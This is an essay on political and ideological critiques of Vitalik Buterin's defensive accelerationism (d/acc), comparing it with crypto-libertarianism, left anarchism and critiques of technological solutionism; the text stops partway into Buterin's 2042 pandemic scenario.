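# Political and ideological critiques of defensive accelerationism

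## What does defensive accelerationism propose?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that people should speed up technologies that protect them and spread power, and take more care with those that do harm or concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. It combines a list of things to build, from air filters to cryptographic identity checks, with the political claim that free societies do better where it is easy to protect oneself and hard to attack others.

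Some political critics say that d/acc is crypto-libertarianism (the view that cryptography and markets should replace much of what states do) under a new name, that it neglects the state and the poor, or that it lets technologists decide for everyone. Accelerationists make the opposite complaint, that it concedes too much to people who fear AI.

### The quarrel of late 2023

Buterin was responding to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published six weeks earlier, on October 16. In roughly 5,200 words, Andreessen (2023) described technology and markets together as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a six-decade campaign against technology. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts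 his own cause* (2023), saw in it a "libertarian-ish aversion to regulation". The manifesto's list of patron saints begins with @BasedBeffJezos, a pseudonymous advocate of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technological progress, above all in AI, should go as fast as possible with few restraints.

In November, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to quit en masse. Many observers saw the affair as a sign of a rift between e/acc and effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The crypto news outlet Unchained discussed d/acc in that context and judged it far more nuanced than the positions Buterin was reacting to.

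Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, published on November 27, took something from each camp. He agreed with the accelerationists that delay does harm. He cited a chart of life expectancy over the last century, on which the overall rise is far larger than the drops during the two world wars, and he thought the US drug regulator far too slow to approve treatments. He disagreed with them about direction, arguing that "maximize profit" would not find the right technologies by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of public concern led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund that work. Both examples involve politics as much as invention, which somewhat undercuts the charge that he forgets politics.

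Buterin shared the safety camp's fear of extinction but disliked its remedies. He complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power", and cited the OpenAI board, five people acting on secret information, as his example. He had also run polls on social media asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single body with a ten-year head start. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin admitted that the polls were small, and people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not a representative sample of the public, but the results do show what his own audience feared.

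### Four words and four kinds of defense

The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Defense refers to the offense-defense balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Decentralization means that protection should not depend on a central authority that decides for everyone what is true or who is dangerous. Democracy covers, among other things, tools that help groups reach decisions together. "Differential" comes from differential technological development, an older idea in effective altruism that means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of that idea, with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

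Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation would. His model is satellite internet in wartime Ukraine. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on global risks, he wished for an equivalent for electricity and food, with independent solar power in every village. Small-scale biological defense includes air filtering, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that local laboratories could make from open instructions. Balvi, a fund that grew out of Buterin's 2021 windfall in the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, supports such projects and requires them to be open source.

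Buterin divides digital defense into two kinds, according to whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. When they can, as when a thief breaks into someone's digital wallet, he calls it cyber defense. This includes hardened operating systems, blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove one fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else. He calls defense against scams and misinformation, where agreement is harder, information defense. His favorite example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which favors notes that users from across the political spectrum approve. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

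Some of the tools Buterin includes do not fit neatly into his categories. Pol.is, a program that looks for points of agreement within a divided community, does not protect anyone from an attacker, and Buterin concedes that a critic could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" such tools into a scheme about defense. He would call this "democracy acceleration" instead.

### From cheap defense to free government

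The political core of d/acc is an argument from geography. A small community in a place that is hard to conquer can hold out against a stronger neighbor without a huge army or a patron, and so can go on governing itself. Buterin's main example is Switzerland, an Alpine country that leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He adds Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples the anthropologist James C. Scott portrayed as living beyond the reach of lowland states.

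Open country has the opposite effect. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Buterin borrowed the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. Islands can safely trade and stay open, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe must conquer or be conquered. His follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), says such conditions tend to end either in a war of all against all until the strongest rules, or with a protector who stays in power permanently. The second outcome matters most for the politics, because people who cannot defend themselves have reason to accept almost any ruler who can defend them, and little means of removing him later.

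The last step of the argument moves from geography, which people can't change, to technology, which they can and which also affects how hard it is to attack or defend. Anyone who wants liberal government therefore has a reason to develop technologies that favor the defender, apart from the lives they may save.

Buterin thinks AI makes this urgent because it threatens the natural protection people still have against despots. Even a despot had limited attention and had to work through subordinates, who could stall. Automated surveillance needs few subordinates. Buterin reasons that if OpenAI can serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, an elite of 500, or a board of five, might control a whole country.

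He also argues that people within a society have less need to coerce each other when they can protect themselves. Faster vaccines leave less reason to go after people who spread disease, secure computers leave less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and better personal filters leave less to fight over in censorship. In his ideal of public health, clean indoor air and vaccines that people can give themselves replace mandates entirely. He grants that this approach fails in some domains, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor.

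In the 2025 essay, Buterin wants defense to work as it does in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". But a castle is also an excellent defensive technology, and it allowed its owner to tax and judge the people in the fields outside, who had no castle. Defensive technology therefore supports freedom only if the people who would otherwise be ruled have it themselves. If only lords can afford it, it protects their rule. The case for d/acc thus requires decentralization as a separate premise, and a good part of the political dispute is about whether actual d/acc technologies help people resist being ruled or help rulers keep their power.

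The historical evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Buterin gives examples that fit his claim but does not compare mountainous countries with flat ones more generally. Afghanistan's mountains, for instance, have sheltered illiberal rulers. This one counterexample does not refute his claim, because he describes only a tendency and credits the Swiss with "excellent political strategy" as well as terrain. But it does suggest that terrain protects whatever regime is there, and that liberalism has to come from something else.

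### Three positions it rejects

Buterin's follow-up, published on January 5, 2025, considers what d/acc would be without "defensive". The result is a decentralized e/acc, which would build everything as long as control is widely spread. Some enthusiasts for decentralized AI are close to this position, and Buterin notes that a few even use the d/acc label while describing their focus as offense. Such a program might keep one faction from ruling the world. But where attack is easy, it leaves a standing risk of catastrophe, which again gives the would-be protector a chance to take power. It also does not address the possibility that AIs disempower humans in general.

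Without decentralization, defensive accelerationism would rely on central authorities for safety. The extreme case Buterin cites is a thought experiment in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to inspect in real time. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and he uses Covid as his example. Governments funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and may have caused the pandemic; the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne; and vaccine mandates provoked a backlash that could last for decades. The laboratory origin is a conjecture, and Buterin presents it only as a possibility. Failures by central authorities also do not by themselves show that decentralized bodies would have done better.

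Without "acceleration", the proposal would become an attempt to slow technology down or give up economic growth. Buterin answers that delay does enormous harm and that, unless the world is totalitarian, it gives the advantage to whoever cheats. He admits that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but does not expect it to work forever.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin also widened the program to include technologies that help people "thrive" as well as those that help them survive. He argued that the two overlap, because solar panels and batteries drive growth and also keep a place running when supplies fail. He described the goal as freedom in two senses: freedom from interference by neighbors, governments or machines, and having the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. He placed this in the classical liberal tradition and named John Stuart Mill. He also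 asked for decentralized ways of funding public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay.

The largest change was that Buterin now proposed specific ways to slow dangerous AI, which he acknowledged the first essay had lacked. He favored legal liability and, if that proved too weak, the ability to impose a temporary "soft pause" on the world's computing power. He still emphasizes the direction of development. In February 2026, the Japanese edition of the trade site Coinspeaker reported that he was again arguing against undirected acceleration and against the idea that whoever builds advanced AI first wins.

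### A friendly reception

The first responses were mostly warm and came from people who disagreed with each other. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought the 2023 essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account about the dangers of AI, had ever shared with approval. Roberts (2023) praised Buterin in a Fortune column, *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, for lacking the contempt for opponents that Roberts saw in Andreessen and the investor Balaji Srinivasan. The user habryka posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, and sympathized with a lot of it but felt torn about the attempt to create an ideology. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, started a program for companies building defensive technology.

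Buterin thought the essay was welcomed because he had taken seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that it might produce a totalitarian world government. Wiblin suggested, more cynically, that everybody liked it because it had not chosen a side. Buterin replied that policy involves more than choosing between fast and slow, and that people who want to build also need to know what to build. That is a fair answer, but the essay was also designed to appeal broadly. Near its end, *My techno-optimism* tells eight audiences, including e/accs, libertarians and public health advocates, why d/acc suits what they already believe. If eight camps can each see d/acc as a version of their own position, it will not meet much early resistance, and its popularity is weak evidence that they agree on anything in particular.

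Little published criticism names d/acc. In the first days, the response closest to a political critique was *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute. Nielsen admired Buterin's essay but observed that it rejects profit as a guide without saying how markets should change. He suspected that he took inequality more seriously than Buterin did. He also grouped d/acc with e/acc and effective altruism as varieties of "technocratic capitalism", in which technology is something done to most people, however much they gain from it, though he found Buterin's vision less high-handed than the others. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) is closer to a restatement, reducing d/acc to two preferences: for technology that small groups can deploy over technology that needs big ones, and for defense over offense. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours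 that everyone seemed to agree with the basic idea. The critics he described asked who would pay for it all and whether it could arrive before powerful AI did, which are not objections to its politics.

The tougher political arguments come mainly from writers criticizing older or broader targets, such as cyberlibertarianism, blockchain governance, or technological solutionism, which treats problems with political or social causes as if a technical product could solve them. These writers were not discussing d/acc, so their arguments count against it only to the extent that it shares the feature they criticize, which has to be shown case by case.

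## Is it crypto-libertarian politics restated?

The critic who comes closest to making this charge about d/acc by name is a friendly one. In the week Buterin's first essay appeared, a self-described crypto veteran wrote in Unchained that it was easy to see d/acc as "a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism" of the Ethereum community. The writer liked that libertarianism and was pointing out the continuity. The writer also praised Buterin for rejecting the idea that unstructured markets bring progress by themselves, and thought the essay had the optimism and openness of Ethereum at its best.

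"Left-wing" is a surprising word here, since most academic critics of cryptocurrency place its politics on the right. An essay carried by Cryptonewz (2021) suggests what the word may mean. It calls Ethereum "minarchist", a term for the view that the state should be limited to the police, the army and the courts. The philosopher Robert Nozick's version of this idea is right-libertarian, but the essay argues that Ethereum's is left-libertarian because the community jointly maintains a public good, the network itself, and then leaves its members alone. This is a thin sense of "left", since Nozick's state also maintains courts and police in common, and neither arrangement limits inequality among its members.

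A hostile critic could argue that d/acc takes the old crypto program, in which code and markets protect people from governments, adds air filters and vaccines, and presents the result as a defense of democracy. Nobody prominent has argued this at length, but critics have been making the case against related ideas for thirty years.

### The case against cyberlibertarianism

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) argued that West Coast technologists had combined the counterculture's dislike of authority with the New Right's faith in markets. In their account, the technologists believed computer networks would free everyone, so they saw no need to choose between the hippies' hopes and the entrepreneurs'. A passage quoted in *Read The Californian Ideology* (BoffoSocko, 2020) describes one of those hopes, that activists would replace both corporate capitalism and big government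 with a "hi-tech 'gift economy'" of freely exchanged information. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money, much of it military, had paid for the early computer industry and the internet, and that the promised freedom was not reaching the poor in California's cities.

Later scholars asked why the mixture appeals. In *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, Uluorta and Quill (2022) describe a belief system whose elements contradict each other but are highly attractive together. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, Thomas Streeter asked what made faith in markets feel "even a little bit thrilling", and looked for the answer in the careers of Ted Nelson and Stewart Brand, two heroes of computer culture. Buterin also names Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, as a forerunner of d/acc.

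Nielsen praised Buterin's d/acc essay for synthesizing ideas that people often think are in tension, such as maximizing profit and maximizing fairness. Barbrook and Cameron would count that same synthesis as a symptom of the ideology they criticize. Which reading is right depends on whether Buterin says what should happen when the ideas conflict, and on some points he does.

The political theorist Langdon Winner introduced the term "cyberlibertarianism" in 1997 for the views of people who think that technology drives history, prize the individual, trust free markets, and expect democracy and community to follow. He objected that they treated the interests of freedom-seeking individuals and enormous profit-seeking firms as the same. He also thought they were vague about power. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010), a post to an online group, quotes him asking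 whether the promised democratization would benefit everybody "or just those who own the latest equipment", and who would get to decide.

Critics looking for the purest form of crypto-libertarianism usually turn to Timothy May, a former Intel physicist. His 1988 *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* predicted that encryption and anonymous networks would let people trade without ever learning each other's names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax, regulate business and keep secrets. May also wrote that the same tools would serve people selling stolen goods and even make assassination markets possible, but he welcomed the change anyway.

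David Golumbia, an American scholar of digital culture, wrote the most hostile account. In *The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016), he traced common talking points about inflation and the Federal Reserve to conspiracy theories of the American far right, and argued that Bitcoin was spreading them among people who would never have called themselves right-wing. His *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024) extends the argument to the whole vocabulary of digital freedom. He observed that people who know that lawyers and democracies disagree about the limits of free speech stop asking about limits when someone says "internet freedom". He thought that slogans about openness and decentralization weaken elected governments' ability to regulate business, even when the people using them are not libertarians and do not intend that effect. Golumbia died in September 2023, two months before Buterin's essay, so any application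 of his argument to d/acc is other people's inference.

In *Centralized or Decentralized?*, a study of the market for digital collectibles, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2023) summarize the left-wing suspicion that the real aim of decentralization is to replace government with "centralized capital". Their own evidence is mixed. Scams were users' biggest worry in their sample of Twitter posts, yet many of the 15 creators and collectors they interviewed hesitated to accept central regulation, and people's opinions tended to follow their interests. The sample is small and covers only one part of the crypto world, but it suggests that for many participants decentralization is partly a slogan, which they hold less firmly when their own money is at stake.

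### Where d/acc came from

The claim that d/acc "restates" crypto-libertarianism could mean that d/acc grew out of that politics, that it has the same content, or that it has the same effects whatever its content. Each reading needs different evidence, and the three are easy to confuse.

Nobody disputes that d/acc came from crypto. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin called it "an extension of the underlying values of crypto" to other areas of technology, and listed those values as decentralization, censorship resistance, and an open global economy and society. This origin doesn't by itself refute d/acc, just as nobody considers email militaristic even though the internet grew out of a US Defense Department project.

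An idea's origin can show a critic where to look for assumptions that made sense in the old setting and fail in the new one. Censorship resistance is attractive in a payment network because a government that can cut off anyone's money can cut off its opponents'. It is less obviously attractive in biology, where the information that nobody can suppress might be instructions for making a dangerous virus. So when Buterin extends crypto's values to a new field, he needs a new argument for each value. He thinks people will trust open-source vaccines more than proprietary ones, but that argument would not cover everything a biologist might publish.

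Buterin also tells the story of crypto's origin selectively. *Against choosing your political allegiances based on who is "pro-crypto"* (Buterin, 2024) traces it to the cypherpunks, a movement for privacy through encryption, and to what he calls their "techno-libertarian ethos". In his account, the main enemy in the 2000s was the copyright lobby, and he recalls a defendant who had to pay $222,000 for illegally downloading 24 songs. Bitcoin then extended the spirit of file sharing to payments. In 2011 he used it to fund articles for *Bitcoin Weekly*, publishing the opening paragraph and holding the rest "for ransom" until donations reached a set amount. He writes that the belief that freedom of payment is central to all other freedoms came later, and that a cynic might say people invented it to justify rising prices.

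This history makes the movement look like a revolt against corporations. It omits May, whose manifesto appeared twenty years before Bitcoin and whose main target was the state. Buterin does quote an exchange in which someone told Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, that cryptography would not solve political problems. Satoshi agreed, but thought it could still win "a new territory of freedom for several years". That ambition is more modest than May's and closer to d/acc's, which is also to shift a balance rather than end politics.

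### What it keeps

Some of the evidence that d/acc restates crypto-libertarian politics comes from Buterin himself. In the part of *My techno-optimism* addressed to libertarians, he called d/acc "a sub-species of techno-libertarianism", though a more pragmatic one that accepts some government intervention today, at least if cultural interventions don't work, to prevent "much worse un-freedom tomorrow". The label is weak evidence, because in the same list he told accelerationists and solarpunks (environmentalists with a taste for technology) that d/acc was a subspecies of their philosophies too. His reasoning about government is stronger evidence. He accepts intervention only after persuasion has failed, and he justifies it as a way to prevent a larger loss of freedom later, whereas a social democrat would think that poverty or illness could be reason enough.

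Other passages also support this reading. Buterin described Ethereum as an attempt at "the old libertarian dream" of a market society in which social pressure, instead of government, keeps monopolies in check. He took one of his hopes for privacy from David Friedman, an anarcho-capitalist economist who thought surveillance might spread through the physical world while cryptography kept life online private. He also used Covid as a case against central authorities. In 2025 he noted that libertarian-leaning economists often support legal liability, his preferred starting point for regulating AI, because it doesn't tie the law to present-day technology.

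It is unclear how far Buterin's defense of public goods departs from libertarianism. He wrote that many people distrust the idea of public goods because governments have used it to justify heavy-handed central planning, and he called this a good critique. He proposed paying for public goods through systems that keep the choice away from planners, such as quadratic funding, which gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. A libertarian can accept all of this as long as the money is voluntary, but it is harder to settle whether a government should tax people for clean air when donations fall short. Buterin credits governments with helping to pay for solar research, which suggests that he would sometimes support such taxes, but he offers no rule for when.

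A hostile reader could also make some use of a sentence near the start of *My techno-optimism*, in which Buterin rejected the view that the best people can do is to keep the world roughly as it is "but with less greed and more public healthcare". In context, he was objecting to the view's limited ambition and did not oppose public healthcare. But he treated it as an unexciting goal, and someone who cannot afford a doctor might rank it higher.

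### What it drops

The differences are also substantial. Andreessen's manifesto, on the website of his venture capital firm a16z, holds that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Buterin replied in *My techno-optimism* that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, in which one supplier tends to win everything. He drew part of his evidence from Ethereum, where Prysm, one of the programs people use to run the network, once had a share above 70 percent. That share fell below 45 percent because community members deliberately worked to reduce it. So when he mentions the old libertarian dream, he is reporting that it half worked, and that even this took a lot of coordinated effort.

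Buterin and Andreessen both distrust central planning. Andreessen takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that knowledge lies with the people at the edges of an economy, closest to the buyer, and that people at the center know nothing. Buterin argues that central plans suit the moment when they are made and work less well as things change. Andreessen concludes that the market should set the direction. Buterin thinks people have to choose it deliberately, and some of his examples of success, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, involve governments. He therefore disagrees with the cyberlibertarians Winner described, who expected technology to produce good outcomes without anyone choosing them.

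Another reason May's program would fail Buterin's test is that an anonymous market in assassinations, though highly decentralized, makes attack easy and defense hard. Under d/acc, tools must favor the people under attack as well as escape control, which rules out much of what crypto-anarchists have been willing to tolerate.

Ethereum had broken with the purists years earlier. In 2016 a thief exploited a bug to drain The DAO, an investment fund on the network. According to Xiao and colleagues, the community split over whether to reverse the transactions. Opponents held that "code is law", meaning that whatever the software allows must stand. The supporters of reversal prevailed, and the losing side kept a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. By rewriting its ledger to undo a theft, the community accepted that collective judgment can override property rules, even without a court.

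Buterin has considered two AI policies that no crypto-anarchist could support, because both would need a state strong enough to enforce them. In 2023 he asked whether the public might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with compulsory open source for the models that remained legal, partly to weaken the profit motive. He did not adopt this combination as a policy.

Buterin names two freedoms as the goal of d/acc, and many libertarians recognize only one of them, the freedom from interference. He is sincerely but loosely committed to the other, which requires knowledge and resources. In his 2023 essay, he treats it as debatable whether social-democratic policies reduce freedom through heavy taxes and the coercion of employers, or increase it by giving ordinary people less to worry about. Nozick, who compared taxes on earnings to forced labor, would have been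 certain that they reduce it, while most social democrats would be certain that they increase it.

Defensive accelerationism looks less like crypto-anarchism than like an older liberalism that favors many centers of power over any single one. Its strong preference for tools that nobody can switch off comes from crypto. "Left-wing libertarianism" is a reasonable name for it if "left-wing" refers to open access and shared infrastructure, since Buterin says much less about redistribution within countries.

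### Politics after the first essay

Golumbia's argument mostly still holds, because it is about a program's effects. A program can reject profit as a guide and still teach talented engineers to see elected government mainly as a threat. If enough of them believe it, regulators lose allies to companies, and the founder's more careful views do little to change that.

The 2024 American election offered a partial test. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had come to support Donald Trump, who was promising to be the "crypto president" and was about to address a Bitcoin conference. That July, Buterin urged people in crypto not to choose politicians by whether they were friendly to the industry. He considered many of the pending crypto bills around the world mostly reasonable. But he complained that Stand With Crypto, a campaign that scored politicians, tracked only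 bills about cryptocurrency and ignored encrypted messaging, privacy and other freedoms he thought just as basic.

His advice included a test that answers Winner's complaint almost exactly. He suggested finding out what a politician really values by looking at a topic where supporting freedom conflicts with supporting corporations, such as the copyright wars of the 2000s. He also warned that authoritarians can be friendly to crypto for their own reasons, and included a photograph of himself with Vladimir Putin in 2018, when many Russian officials said they were open to it. He wrote that the Russian government has since welcomed crypto as a way around other countries' restrictions, while punishing citizens who use it to escape its own. A crypto-libertarian who believed that the technology itself favors freedom would have trouble explaining this.

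In the same essay, Buterin made his sharpest remark about the left, accusing "statist egalitarian politics" of a blind spot. He argued that it protects domestic workers with tariffs that often hurt workers abroad, although two thirds of global inequality lies between countries. This objection is egalitarian, and few free-market libertarians would start from global inequality. But it treats tariffs as representative of a tradition that also built public schools and health services, and it doesn't address the third of inequality that lies within countries. Buterin's claim that cryptocurrency is already flattening the world economy rests on cases he says he has seen personally.

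His warning does not seem to have changed the industry's course. White's *The year of technoligarchy* describes how Trump brought technology executives into power in 2025 to dismantle regulators and write their own rules. This supports the critics' view of where much of the industry's politics led. It is poor evidence about d/acc, because its author had argued publicly against that bargain. But it also shows how little his arguments influence the industry when they conflict with its financial interests.

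Since then Buterin has written more about corporate power. In his essay *Balance of power*, from the end of 2025, he starts from the fear of big business, big government and big mobs, and asks how to keep the benefits of large organizations without letting any of them dominate. The policies he discusses with approval include the European Union's rule making USB-C the common charging port and bans on the non-compete agreements that stop employees from taking what they know to a rival. Both are ordinary regulations that limit what companies may do in order to spread knowledge and control more widely.

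In a statement on January 10, 2026, Vitalik Buterin called for a "sovereign web" that would protect users from manipulation and data extraction by companies, BeInCrypto reported. He praised another developer for treating exploitative corporate products as a primary enemy even when they do not violate the non-aggression principle, the libertarian rule against using force first. This may be his clearest break with libertarian theory, which holds that no one is entitled to stop a company that uses no force or fraud. Two months later, he complained of overreach by both corporations and governments and admitted that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better", according to Bankless in *Vitalik: Ethereum Should Be "Sanctuary Tech"*.

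### Decentralization without crypto

Anarchists were arguing for decentralization more than a century before blockchains existed, and most of them were on the left. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wanted self-governing communities to join in federations that they could revise or dissolve. He accepted possession based on use and labor but attacked property that lets an owner draw income from other people's work. Peter Kropotkin wanted goods to go to whoever needed them. In the twentieth century, Murray Bookchin proposed that town assemblies send delegates to a confederation and recall them at will. Buterin's examples of freedom protected by terrain include Switzerland and highland Zomia, whose societies he calls anarchist.

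In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) updates the tradition for an economy in which machines do most of the work. He proposes a "Liberation Stack" of six layers (energy, manufacturing, food, communication, knowledge and governance) and sets conditions for each. Every layer needs at least two implementations that can run independently, and nobody may withhold the data, keys or hardware a user would need to switch. Rules and software must be open to inspection. So far, a supporter of d/acc could agree with almost all of this.

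An earlier draft of the paper considered cryptocurrencies, smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain) and organizations that run on them. Garrido-Merchán dropped them because he concluded that they bring back "wealth-weighted domination" in cryptographic form. This objection applies to d/acc only where it relies on systems in which influence grows with holdings. Buterin has conceded that Carbonvote, a poll that helped Ethereum settle disputes in 2016 and 2017, had this problem. It counted coins instead of people, and a few wealthy holders dominated the outcome. He proposed adding other signs of membership, such as attendance at events and work on the software. Coins would still count, so this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

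The two programs also differ about the state. Garrido-Merchán calls his framework anarchist but does not want to abolish government. He treats the democratic state as a legitimate provider of research and infrastructure, and as an enforcer where only regulation will work. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that many overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource better than either a market or a single government. He acknowledges that her evidence concerns particular resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and doesn't show how to run a whole economy. Buterin's liberalism is compatible with much the same arrangement, but he usually turns to the state later and more reluctantly.

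The largest difference concerns what people owe each other. Garrido-Merchán requires every layer to guarantee each member a subsistence minimum, whether or not that person can contribute. He calls this redistribution and says the community must bear the cost openly. D/acc has no equivalent requirement. Its advocates hope defensive tools will be cheap, open and widely available, but this doesn't oblige anyone to provide for anyone else.

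Garrido-Merchán's framework has less of a track record than d/acc, as he acknowledges. His six case studies, among them Wikipedia, the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain and the autonomous region of Rojava in Syria, illustrate only parts of the design, and he coded his historical evidence alone. He also notes that large commons depend on substantial outside money and infrastructure. But the comparison shows that distrust of central power need not lead to crypto-libertarianism. Buterin and Garrido-Merchán would both want a village to have its own solar panels, so that nobody far away could cut off its electricity. Garrido-Merchán would also ask who owns the panels, and whether a family that can't pay still gets light.

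## Does it treat political problems as engineering problems?

Better solar panels don't settle the political question of who should own a village's panels. Critics of technological solutionism think engineers often pass over such questions, hoping that a good enough device will make them unnecessary. Evgeny Morozov, the best known of these critics, was writing about Silicon Valley ten years before d/acc existed, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to it. Nielsen made a milder version of the point about d/acc itself. He observed that much progress comes from social ideas such as voting and civil rights, and that some has come from abandoning technologies such as asbestos. He wanted to make this explicit, though he thought Buterin understood it.

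### A defense of the shortcut

According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, Alvin Weinberg, longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. He meant it as praise. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas building a reactor takes relatively few decisions. He therefore asked how many social problems people could get around by turning them into technical ones. For example, safer cars protect drunk drivers without changing their behavior, and a woman with an intrauterine device decides about contraception once instead of every day, as she would with the pill.

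Weinberg acknowledged that technical solutions to social problems are "incomplete and metastable" and tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with doing more for peace than religious leaders had. But he considered that peace fragile, partly because an aggressor still had the advantage. He proposed more technology in response. Civil defense, which he called "passive defense", would correct the imbalance between offense and defense, and cheap nuclear energy would let poor countries supply themselves. He anticipated much of d/acc, including the preference for shelter over counterattack and the hope that local supply will leave people less to fight about.

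He nevertheless conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could make problems less intractable and buy time for reform. His forecasts also give some reason to doubt that the technical part is easy. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalination plants would be springing up on many of the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but countries built hardly any.

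### When the fix changes the problem

Morozov borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning. In an excerpt from his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), published in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he applied it to people who recast complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He objected to how solutionists define problems, not only to their use of quick fixes for hard ones. He argued that the inefficiency or ambiguity they want to remove may be useful, and that by the time they have solved the problem, it "becomes something else entirely".

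His example was online education. A course in which hundreds of thousands of students grade each other's work may convey facts well. But universities also try to teach critical thinking, and the president of Williams College had reported that the amount of personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success there. If administrators define education as delivering information, the online course solves the problem, and they have a reason to stop paying for the professors.

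Morozov made the argument more political in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* (2013), an interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll. He objected to replacing laws that regulate industries with apps that regulate citizens. Applied to d/acc, the worry would be that someone who owns a good air filter has less reason to campaign for a ventilation standard.

Schüll then asked Morozov about his own habits. Morozov kept his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timed lock so that he could write, and he admitted that a critic could call this "a gated community at the level of my self". He defended it by saying that he spent the time he saved criticizing solutions like the safe. Supporters of d/acc could make a similar argument, since they think people who are safe from attack have more room for politics. Whether people would use that room for politics is an empirical question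 that Morozov's example alone can't settle.

Morozov and Buterin also have some intellectual influences in common. Morozov's earlier critics of solutionism include James C. Scott and Jane Jacobs, who attacked the arrogance of urban planners. Buterin admires Scott's account of highland Zomia and shares both writers' suspicion of planners. The solutionism critique implies that he should be equally suspicious of inventors, including the ones he funds.

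### Three rules

Weinberg admired fixes and Morozov distrusted them, but neither offered a way to tell in advance which ones would work. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and the economist Richard Nelson of Columbia proposed one in *Nature* in December 2008. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, and Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, both give their rules in the same words:

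1. "The technology must largely embody the cause-effect relationship connecting problem to solution."
2. People must be able to judge what the fix achieves by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research and development is "most likely to contribute decisively to solving a social problem", the last rule holds, if the work goes into "improving a standardized technical core that already exists".

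Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a dysfunctional health system, which they thought America had. Its success is also easy to see. Pielke notes that polio cases in the United States fell from almost 58,000 in 1953 to none in 2000. And researchers have been improving the same basic technique for two centuries. By contrast, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson found no method of teaching reading that had achieved lasting dominance, and no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century.

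The rules have a mixed record as forecasts. Hill reports that when Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change, they favored research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become cheap and widespread, while air capture remains tiny. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, since Alessandro Volta invented the battery without an established theory or technique to build on. They recommend using the rules to screen technologies. Experts would score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule would make the combined score zero. Used this way, the rules can show where a d/acc technology depends on something outside the device.

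### A pandemic in 2042

Near the start of *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin tells a short story about how his program might work. It is 2042, and the media are reporting a possible new pandemic in your city. The last two threats did not become pandemics because wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media detected them very early. This time, prediction markets show a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases.

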